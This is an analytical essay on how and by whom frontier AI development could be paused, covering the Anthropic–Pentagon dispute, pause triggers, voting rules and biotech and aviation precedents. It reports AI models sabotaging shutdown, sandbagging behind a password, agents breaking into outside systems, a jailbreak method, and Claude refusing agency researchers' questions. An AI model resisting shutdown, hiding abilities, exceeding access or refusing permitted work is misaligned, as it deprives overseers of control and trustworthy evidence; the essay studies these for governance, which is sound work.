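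Belfield doesn't weight his criteria, and one can dispute treating them as equals. Adding up ranks is crude, because ranks don't show how far apart the projects are, but it shows how the weights affect the result. With equal weights, the allied project scores 10 and the others 16 each, where lower is better. A private project would tie with the allied one only if feasibility counted four times as much as each of the other criteria. There is a case for weighting it that heavily, because a project that never happens can't be safe or legitimate. "Non-adversarial" and "peaceful" also overlap, since both concern how rival states react. Without "peaceful", the allied project still wins, but the national project moves ahead of the private one.

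A more serious doubt is who would run the partnership. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and to notify or consult its allies, who could complain or withdraw but would probably have no vote. The computers would be in the United States, guarded by its security agencies. The partnership's high ranks for legitimacy and resistance to misuse therefore depend on the allies' willingness to leave, though some of them rely on the United States for their defence.

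An international consortium that included China would partly address Beijing's complaint, and would bring the rival on which the American argument depends into the project. It would probably do well on legitimacy and peace. Belfield calls a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because AI has so many military uses and the risk of espionage is so high. The coalition that Amodei proposes is looser than either kind of joint project. Democracies would share chips and safety standards but keep full authority over their own affairs, and other countries could join once they met the standards.

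The remaining option is to give powerful AI to everyone by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. This is the only option without a single holder who could become a tyrant. Belfield leaves out open-source projects because they couldn't afford the training, but a rich company can pay for the training and publish the weights.

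Open release is also the hardest option to reconcile with a pause, because nobody can recall a model that strangers have already copied. Anthropic's main objection is that users can remove the safeguards. According to the blog gu-log (2026), Anthropic's May paper cites a US government test that used a common method of getting round safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528, a Chinese model, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Open models can also help defenders. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief notes that a Chinese one helped the AI company Hugging Face fend off OpenAI's strongest model. It also criticises people who want to restrict access for rarely explaining who would decide, or why the people deciding would be safer.

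### Governments, companies and the dispute over Claude

Amodei ranks the potential holders of powerful AI that he fears, starting with the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies. Ranking companies last is convenient for a chief executive, though he admits that it is awkward for him to discuss them at all. He puts them last because they lack the legitimacy and machinery of a state, so much of what they would need to do to seize power is illegal. But they know best how to use their models, and could try to manipulate the tens or hundreds of millions of people who talk to those models. A democratic government has an army and a police force, but it is restrained by the law and by the need for many people to cooperate in any abuse. Amodei fears that drones could remove the need for cooperation,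 because a handful of people could run an army of them. He concluded in June that AI cannot safely be "fully entrusted" to governments or to companies.

By then Anthropic was in a legal fight over this. In July 2025 it had signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes. The talks failed, and on 3 March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, barred the company from the department's supply chain under two laws. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the supply chain risk label normally goes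 to firms with ties to foreign adversaries, and that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. The dispute is separate from the White House's June order against Anthropic's models.

Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August a federal court in California struck down one of the designations, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. His department had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency,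 and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that soldiers might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the legal test is "what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

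The September ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in department work, but it doesn't bar the rest of the federal government from using it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the rehearing. That same day, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was still a risk and that its terms ruled out battlefield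 management and weapons development, a good deal more than the two limits the company describes.

The department can fairly argue that an elected government shouldn't need a contractor's permission to fight a war. Anthropic can answer that refusing to sell something is very different from ruling anybody, and that "all lawful purposes" permits too much when the law hasn't kept up with the technology. For example, Amodei thinks it would probably be constitutional for the government to record every public conversation in the country, and AI could now make use of the recordings. One can accept both courts' results by holding that a government may stop buying a product that might refuse its orders, but may not punish the seller for criticising it. The two are hard to tell apart when the same officials may be doing both in the same week.

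### Binding whoever holds it

Some scholars think it is a mistake to search for the right hands. Free Systems argues that what matters is which constraints bind the holder, whoever that is, and that good constraints don't rely on the holder's virtue. After 1688, English monarchs needed Parliament's consent to change taxes or the terms of their loans. They had reason to keep the bargain because Parliament funded the state and could credibly threaten to remove them. Anthropic, by contrast, writes, interprets and enforces Claude's constitution, and could rewrite it at any time. The essay calls this arrangement "enlightened absolutism" and proposes an outside board that could delay a model's release by 90 days.

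Amodei agrees up to a point. He wants checks on both governments and companies, and offers Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one example. But even a board with power over Anthropic's models could not control a laboratory in Beijing or a secret military project, so anyone who fears those will still care who is ahead in AI.

But this view changes what a claimant has to prove. A democracy that wants to lead in AI would have to show that somebody can overrule its government, which is easier to check than whether its leaders mean well. In August a judge told the Defense Department that it had broken the law, but in September a higher court let it keep excluding the same company under a different law.

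## How is it judged that the moment to pause has come, and how many must agree?

Any check on the holder of powerful AI needs a trigger, the evidence or event that should set off a pause. The trigger could be a model reaching a certain level of capability, a poor test result, something going wrong in practice, a failure to show that the system is safe, or checking that has fallen too far behind development. Different people hold the evidence for each of these, so choosing a trigger partly determines who decides.

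### Five kinds of trigger

A capability threshold is a level of skill at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, commits the company to halt further development at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity until it has specified good enough safeguards, as the legal scholar Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop*. The developer designs the tests for whether a model has reached a threshold, and normally interprets the results. It may underrate the model because its testers didn't find a way to bring out a skill, or because the model did badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In one demonstration, researchers trained a model to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. A threshold can also stop useful work, since a model that is good at finding software flaws can help people repair them.

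Other evaluations look at what a model tends to do, or at whether its safeguards hold. Perez describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, some of which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs. A developer might reasonably stop work after such a result, but the situations in these experiments are artificial, and models often treat them as possible tests. In other tests, which used realistic and harmless tasks, the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16 per cent. A good result can mislead as well. Monitors often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this isn't always an accurate picture of the model's goals. Outside evaluators can gather and interpret such evidence themselves, but only for models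 that the developer lets them test.

When an incident reaches beyond a company, outsiders may hold some of the evidence. In July, Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The number of incidents a company knows about also depends partly on how hard it looks. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, later four, in which Claude had got into real organisations' systems.

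People can agree on the facts and still draw opposite conclusions. The July incident hurt nobody and did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. An optimist could answer that Hugging Face's defences worked. A long period without incidents would be ambiguous too. Perez points out that a more capable system might attempt only what it expected to get away with, so if visible misbehaviour fell, that might mean the danger had become harder to see.

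A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. If the lack of a safety case triggers a pause, work stops until somebody supplies one. OpenAI did something close to this in August, when it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that its models behave as people intend (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The developer writes the safety case and, unless an outsider reviews it, also judges it. A persuasive case can still be wrong, and a strict enough reviewer might never accept one. Anthropic warns in its policy that advanced AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might also be good at obscuring evidence. It therefore asks for "very high evidentiary standards", which Perez thinks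 is a poor answer to a system that can tamper with the evidence.

The remaining trigger is a review that has fallen behind development. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. The developer has both figures, and an outsider could compare them. But the comparison measures haste, which is only loosely related to danger, and a company could improve its figures by checking less. Anthropic, for example, has delayed its next pre-training run to catch up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that it helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number doesn't measure how serious the issues were, but it suggests that much was left to check. Anthropic will decide for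 itself in January whether it has made enough progress to begin the run.

### What a rule fixed in advance leaves open

Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move past a preset level. Rosenbacke and colleagues admire this arrangement because the exchange wrote the rule when everyone was calm, so nobody has to win an argument during a panic. It works partly because a share price is a public number that no trader can redefine. There is no such number for a model's ability to attack computers or deceive its overseers. Someone has to choose the test and the level that counts as dangerous, so a fixed rule gives much of the discretion to whoever makes those choices.

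OpenAI's threshold shows how much discretion a developer can keep under a published rule. On 7 August the company reported that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. Under its framework, further development halts at that level. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but development continued. The company can argue that "may have reached" is different from "has reached", and that isolation dealt with the immediate danger. The rule didn't settle whether these measures were enough, so OpenAI made that decision itself. Eleven days after its report, it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, citing both Astra and the July incident.

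By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework itself, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). There is a reasonable case for revising it. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) compares companies' if-then commitments, which promise certain safeguards if a model gains certain abilities, to the first version of a product. They are often vague and poorly justified, but companies can try them and fix their faults, whereas a mature science of AI risk could take decades to develop. However, the freedom to revise commitments also lets a company change the conditions for a safeguard just as its model begins to meet them.

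OpenAI announced a more mechanical rule in August for alarms during training and testing. Automated detectors monitor the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, with the aim of alerting staff within 30 minutes. If a case looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they must pause the activity. This rule leaves much less room for argument than a word like "Critical", but someone still chooses how sensitive the detectors are. That person may have more influence over how often work stops than the staff who respond to the alarms.

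People may not follow even a clear rule when the moment comes. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but Perez cites a finding that pilots do so in only about 3 per cent of such cases.

### Whose knowledge counts

Perez distinguishes the trigger for a stop from what he calls epistemic standing. The trigger is the evidence that justifies stopping, and epistemic standing is whose knowledge counts in establishing or disputing that evidence. Suppose two countries both require a halt if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. In one, only the developer's tests count, while in the other, a university biologist who gets a different result can require the regulator to investigate. The trigger is the same, but the second country will probably stop more models, some of them wrongly.

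To support its June order against Anthropic's models, the US government cited a demonstrated way of getting round their safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. The two sides disagreed about whether such a weakness justified withdrawing the models (the trigger) and whose assessment should be final (standing). Perez considers standing the heart of the dispute.

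Perez finds that most existing rules rely on what the company knows. The company usually knows most about its model, but it also has the most to lose from a halt. Banks and hospitals that use AI often encounter failures before the developer does, yet they can't inspect the model. Airlines depend less on aircraft makers because they employ their own engineers and because independent investigators examine accidents. Perez proposes that the European Union's rules require the authority to evaluate credible evidence from an organisation using a system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

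Giving more parties standing to seek a pause has drawbacks. Rivals could submit weak evidence to slow a competitor, and an authority that must answer everyone may answer slowly. People who have the power to stop something also may not use it. In February 2026 an escalator at a station in Massachusetts trapped a man by his clothing, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The danger was obvious and anyone was allowed to act. An engineer deciding whether an odd log entry justifies stopping a training run faces a far harder decision.

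### Pausing early or waiting for clear evidence

The main argument for pausing early is that a pause takes time to arrange. In his June essay, Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. If a law and a system of inspection would take two years to set up, legislators have to act on the evidence they have two years before the danger arrives. Clear evidence may also never arrive if more capable models are better at hiding their faults. An early pause would also give governments and companies some experience to use in a later one.

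Waiting has advantages too. Researchers learn more from capable models, which was Amodei's objection to pausing in 2023. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Taken alone, this argument would always favour waiting a little longer, because researchers should learn even more from next year's models. Amodei does not draw that conclusion because he thinks the models are already informative and will soon reach critical levels of capability. Voters may also refuse a second, more necessary pause if a government has already halted AI on thin evidence and nothing happened. Karnofsky warns that premature rules can be badly designed and obstruct progress, though he also thinks that moving too slowly could mean tolerating high levels of risk.

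These arguments partly concern different things. The need for preparation is a reason to build the means of pausing early, while the value of studying better models is a reason to delay the pause itself. Anthropic in June and the employees in July asked for the means first. That position is consistent, but somebody would still have to recognise later when to pause.

When the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof decides whether work continues because supporters of a pause haven't shown danger, or stops because developers haven't shown safety. OpenAI's alarm procedure divides this burden sensibly. A detector must first find something suspicious, and staff must then either show that it is harmless or pause. A regulator could do the same by requiring some credible evidence of danger before asking a developer to justify continuing.

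How much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to pause needlessly and how bad it would be not to pause when a pause was needed. If a catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as a six-month delay, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Demanding proof beyond reasonable doubt would then be absurd. But a pause that doesn't reduce the risk does no good, however high the risk is. Anyone can justify almost any halt by imagining a large enough disaster, which is a reason to ask for some evidence that the disaster is possible and that a pause would help.

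### How many must agree?

Developers who share all their evidence may still disagree about what to do. If each of them can take a risky step alone, the most optimistic one effectively decides for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even if nobody is selfish. Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. One grazier, Thomas Austin, did so in 1859, thinking a few could do little harm, and the rabbits overran large areas of farmland.

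In their model, each party estimates the value of a step to the common good and wants to go ahead if its estimate is above zero. The estimate equals the true value plus a random error. For example, five developers might be considering whether to let a new model design its own successor. The step's true value is −1, so they shouldn't take it. The errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1.

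A developer wrongly approves if its error is greater than +1, which has a probability of about 0.16. Each correctly holds back with a probability of 0.84, so the chance that all five do is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 0.42. So if any one of them can go ahead, somebody takes the harmful step 58 per cent of the time. Under majority rule, at least three must make the same mistake, which happens about 3 per cent of the time. If all five must approve, they wrongly do so about 0.01 per cent of the time (0.16 to the fifth power).

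Now suppose the true value is +1, so the developers should take the step. Each developer has a 0.16 probability of wrongly rejecting it, and under unanimity one rejection blocks it, so the good step fails 58 per cent of the time.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Harmful step (−1) goes ahead | Good step (+1) is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 (majority) | 3% | 3% |
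| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.01% | 58% |

Frontier developers are currently close to the top row of the table, because a developer that wants to continue needs no rival's approval. A coordinated pause requires everyone to join, so a single holdout can spoil it. Bostrom and colleagues treat spoiling as the same problem in reverse, with vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. A holdout does harm if the pause is a good idea, but protects everyone if it is a mistake. Giving several actors the power to stop all work creates a similar problem. If each of five governments could halt frontier work worldwide, good work would often stop because one of them was too pessimistic.

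A developer can partly correct for the unilateralist's curse by itself. If it is about to go ahead and the others have all held back, it should ask why it alone expects a good result. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold for acting when the true values of possible steps are also spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With two parties, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. The post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that the curse is therefore not inevitable in every group. But the correction assumes that everybody wants the common good and can do some difficult reasoning. A company that expects to profit from going ahead has a motive to skip the correction.

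The alternative is to let someone else's decision settle the matter. Even a rule that the tallest chief executive decides for everyone would reduce the chance of the harmful step from 58 to 16 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues mention this rule mainly to show that even an arbitrary rule helps, and prefer existing laws or a majority vote. Their slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought", describes what a content-independent reason to obey requires. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas 2013), compares this with Raz's account of authority, since each party does better by following the group's decision than by acting on its own judgement. National laws may not be enough, though, because the country most favourable to a step may still permit it.

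### When developers make the same mistakes

The example assumes that the five developers err independently, but real developers read the same research, hire one another's staff and face similar commercial pressure. If their errors were identical, the harmful step would go ahead 16 per cent of the time under every rule, because all five would approve it or none would.

If the correlation between any two developers' errors is 0.5, their mistakes are more likely to coincide, so the chance that at least one goes ahead falls from 58 to about 41 per cent. But the chance that a majority approves rises from 3 to about 11 per cent, and the chance that all five approve rises from 0.01 to about 1.5 per cent. Requiring unanimity is then still fairly safe, though a mistaken approval is about 150 times more likely than if the developers' errors were independent. The 2013 paper notes that majority voting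 can tolerate some correlation, and the 11 per cent risk is still lower than the 16 per cent risk of letting one developer decide.

A shared bias is worse. Suppose all five developers overrate the step by 1 because they would all make money from it. On average the harmful step now looks neutral, so each developer approves it half the time, and so does a majority. At least one developer approves it 97 per cent of the time. Adding a sixth developer with the same bias would do little good. Giving votes to people whose income doesn't depend on going ahead would help more, although regulators may have the opposite bias if the public blames them for disasters but not for cures that never appeared.

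Who gets a vote therefore matters. Bostrom and colleagues observe that a vote among those able to take a step leaves out anyone who could have developed the ability but thought doing so unwise. A company that refused to build frontier models because they seemed too dangerous would have no say, and the remaining voters would be more optimistic than the group that first considered the question. Such a vote also leaves out millions of people whom the decision affects. But the group might fairly exclude a developer that intends to ignore the result, since it would influence the others without giving up anything itself.

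### Vetoes and steps that nobody can undo

Before a rocket launch, the controller asks each station whether to proceed, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. This rule suits launches because the crew can usually try again the next day but can't call the rocket back once it has launched. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer the rule as a model of who can say no, and argue more generally that people control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent it beforehand.

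The five-developer example gives a rough idea of when a veto is worthwhile. If harmful and good steps come up equally often, and the error rates are those in the table, unanimity does better than majority rule only when letting a harmful step go ahead does at least 18 times as much harm as blocking a good one. Publishing a dangerous model's weights might meet that threshold, because nobody can recall them. Running the same model for a week on isolated computers probably wouldn't, if its developer can switch it off. Bostrom and colleagues add that reversible mistakes still waste resources, and that people who disagree may keep doing and undoing the same thing.

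Repeated decisions strengthen the case for a veto over irreversible steps. Suppose the five developers reconsider the same harmful step every month, and their errors are independent of each other and of earlier months. The chance that a majority approves the step at least once in six months is about 17 per cent. If approval must be unanimous, the chance is below 0.1 per cent. A single mistaken approval is final when the step is irreversible, whereas the developers could correct a reversible one a month later.

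Delay can also cause irreversible harm, since a good step that the group blocks this year may come too late for some patients. In the model everyone votes sincerely, but a real developer might use a veto to block a rival's harmless project or to demand a concession in return for approval. Reserving vetoes for a short list of steps and requiring holders to give reasons could limit both problems.

### When acting alone turns out well

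History gives some support to people who defy the group. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now recognise as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries opposed them. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses the concession about mavericks against their conclusion.

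Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did some good. The 2013 version adds that humanity may have been lucky. If the benefits of scientific discoveries are correlated, centuries of separate gambles may amount to one large bet on science that happened to succeed. The historical record is also weakest as evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

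The 2013 version raises another objection that applies well to AI companies. Teaching a group to act together helps it whether or not its aims are good. If the members of a criminal cartel all deferred to a majority of the bosses, the cartel would last longer, but everyone else would be better off if the members fell out. Five developers that learn to vote on safety might also learn to protect their shared position from newcomers or regulators. An employee who leaked evidence of a danger the developers had agreed to ignore would be defying the group's decision, much as Ellsberg did, but a large majority might support the leak if the public had a vote.

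## Who has halted a technology before, and by what right?

In 1974 molecular biologists faced a real version of the five developers' problem. Any well-equipped laboratory could run an experiment that others thought dangerous, and no law prevented it. The biologists voluntarily halted such experiments, and their halt is still the best-known precedent for pausing a technology. Since then, the US government has held up virus research by withholding money, scientists have called for a worldwide halt to making gene-edited babies, and aviation regulators have grounded an airliner by legal order.

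### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. By 1973 they could put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some feared that an escaped strain would spread antibiotic resistance or cause cancer. In a letter published in *Science* in July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One type could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. The signatories admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

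The scientists who called for a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 wrote as a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, but neither they nor the academy could order a laboratory to stop. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that every laboratory complied anyway. Berg led the initiative and so was not a neutral judge of it, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* also describes the moratorium as universally observed.

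The letter had called for an international meeting, and it took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg chose the participants. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, counts about 90 Americans, 60 people from 12 other countries and 16 journalists. On the last morning an overwhelming majority agreed that "the pause is over" and that work should resume with safeguards. Four or five people then voted against the detailed statement. Two of them had signed the 1974 letter: James Watson, who wanted fewer restrictions, and Stanley Cohen, who refused to support wording he had not seen.

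The wider public had no vote. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely alone. The group wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a larger part in the decision, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, adds that nobody came from China or the Global South. He also reports that a few weeks earlier Berg had discovered that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly taken out a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

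The day after the conference, a new committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The full guidelines followed in June 1976. They bound only NIH-funded research (Congressional Research Service, 1982), though other federal agencies later adopted them for the work they funded. The NIH could withhold grants from laboratories that broke the rules, but private companies didn't need grants, and Congress passed none of the bills that would have covered them.

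The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, went further in July 1976. With Harvard planning a special laboratory for the research, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the riskier experiments. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) complained that supposedly safer experiments continued, although nobody had measured whether they were safer. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the universities complied because the council had asked them to. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

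The council also asked for a review board. In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), city manager James Sullivan explained why he had kept experts in the field off it. They disagreed about the hazards, he could find few who had not already taken a side, and some residents objected to scientists controlling experiments in which those scientists had an interest. He named eight local people to the board, including a nurse, a nun, a structural engineer and a former mayor. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

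In February 1977 the Cambridge City Council passed the *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* by nine votes to none. The ordinance made the NIH guidelines compulsory for all recombinant DNA research in the city, regardless of who funded it, and banned the most hazardous experiments. Offenders faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories.

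The disasters that people feared did not happen. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health. Distillations reports that Watson came to call the moratorium "a silly emotional response". Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it issued the guidelines, thinks it unfair to judge the decision by what scientists learned later. The moratorium lasted only about seven months, but the NIH didn't substantially relax its restrictions until the end of 1978. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that self-governance by scientists may win the public's acquiescence for a while but eventually breeds distrust.

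### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, often to learn how a natural strain might start a pandemic. After two groups made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, a moratorium stopped H5N1 research for a year, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. In October 2014 the White House announced a broader halt. According to the US health department (HHS), federal agencies would stop funding studies that made influenza, SARS or MERS more harmful, or more easily spread among mammals by respiratory droplets.

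The government used its control over its own grants rather than a ban. It also asked scientists already doing such experiments, whoever funded them, to "voluntarily pause", according to Newsday's *White House halts funding for flu virus experiments*. A funder's right to stop paying is hard to deny, as is the Defense Department's right to stop buying Claude. But withholding grants doesn't stop scientists who don't need them. Popular Science's *U.S. To Stop Funding Superviruses, For Now* pointed out that some of the best-known experiments, including a Dutch team's work on H5N1, had taken place outside the United States.

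Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that the announcement surprised many of the researchers it affected and left them unsure how to proceed. The pause was to last until the government adopted a policy on such research. Chemistry World's *US agencies temporarily suspend funding certain ‘gain-of-function’ research* gave 2015 as the expected date, but the policy was not adopted until 2017. A condition for ending a pause gives little protection against delay when the body that imposed the pause must also meet the condition. The policy did not settle the debates over gain-of-function research, which Cobb describes as among the most acrimonious in biotechnology.

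### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui told a conference in Hong Kong that he had edited the genes of embryos and that twin girls had been born. The twins could pass the changes on to their own children. The following March, *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, by Lander, Baylis and colleagues, called for a worldwide halt to making children with heritable edits. The 18 authors included Berg, who had first called for a moratorium 45 years earlier, and two pioneers of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. The proposal exempted laboratory research and edits that children can't inherit, according to *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* (Getz and Dellaire, 2019).

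The scientists who signed the call for a moratorium had expertise and moral standing but no authority over anyone, so they addressed it to the world's governments. They also did not speak for their whole field. Jennifer Doudna, another CRISPR pioneer, did not sign and preferred to let national science academies develop international standards, according to Stem Cell Network NRW's *Call for Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing Published*.

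Critics quoted in BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* doubted that a moratorium would have deterred He, who had worked in secret and against a clear scientific consensus. They were probably right, but a rule that doesn't deter the most determined offender can still help hospitals, funders and colleagues know what to refuse. In December 2019 a Chinese court jailed He for three years for practising medicine illegally.

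This moratorium has no end date because no world body ever put it into force. International summits have since opposed the practice, most recently in 2023, and Cobb notes that most countries forbid it. Scientists can help establish such a norm, but its force depends on national laws, which each country can change. South Africa was still debating in November 2026 whether to ever allow the practice.

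### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Ethiopian and several other airlines then stopped flying the model on their own initiative, grounding 393 aircraft, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Grounding*. Governments then began to close their airspace to it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates Boeing, at first refused to ground the plane, and its acting head said on 12 March that it had no basis for doing so.

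The FAA reversed its position the next day, hours after Canada had joined some 40 other countries in barring the plane (Miller and Gillies, *Boeing 737 Max 8s grounded in US, Canada after crashes*, 2019). President Trump had called for an emergency order, according to the Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). The FAA cited new evidence from the wreckage, which together with satellite data suggested that the two crashes might have had the same cause. The evidence was real, but pressure from the president and other countries very likely influenced the decision too.

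The emergency order, the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), rested on a federal statute that lets the agency act immediately once its head determines there is a safety emergency. The order barred US airlines from flying the plane anywhere and everyone else from flying it in US territory, except to finish a flight already in the air. The agency did not have to hold a hearing or get anyone's agreement first, and passengers had no formal say. Boeing recommended the grounding that day while saying it had full confidence in the plane, according to Business Jet Traveler.

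The order stayed in force until 18 November 2020, when the FAA lifted it after a 20-month review of the plane's automated flight controls. In November 2018, before the second crash, the agency had warned airlines in an emergency directive that a faulty sensor could make the system push the plane into a dive. So for four months the FAA had the legal authority to ground the plane and did not use it. Regulators abroad could act sooner because each controlled its own airspace and did not need American permission.

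### How well the precedents fit AI

Berg doubted in 2004 that the Asilomar approach would work for newer disputes, partly because economic self-interest often complicates them. It certainly complicates disputes over AI. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do, and says that pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the 737 MAX's limitations. This slightly overstates the contrast, because the Asilomar biologists also competed fiercely and their universities were already seeking to profit from the work.

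Several competing airlines grounded their Boeing 737 MAX planes before any regulator made them. They had a strong reason to, because frightened passengers could book with a rival. A dangerous AI model may frighten its users less, especially if the people at risk aren't the company's customers. Commercial rivalry is therefore a better argument against relying on self-restraint than against a mandated pause. The FAA's order kept the 737 MAX out of service for 20 months, even though Boeing and the airlines had a great deal of money at stake.

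Control through funding would be harder to copy for AI. The NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research, whereas frontier developers get their money from investors and customers. A government could refuse to buy their products, but that would not stop a company with many other buyers. Advanced chips are a closer equivalent to an NIH grant, since a developer can't train a frontier model without them.

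A pause in AI development should be easier to agree on in one respect, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, whereas Berg's letter needed the cooperation of laboratories all over the world. But the biologists gave up only two types of experiment and could carry on with others, while a company that stopped training new models would be giving up its main way of staying competitive.

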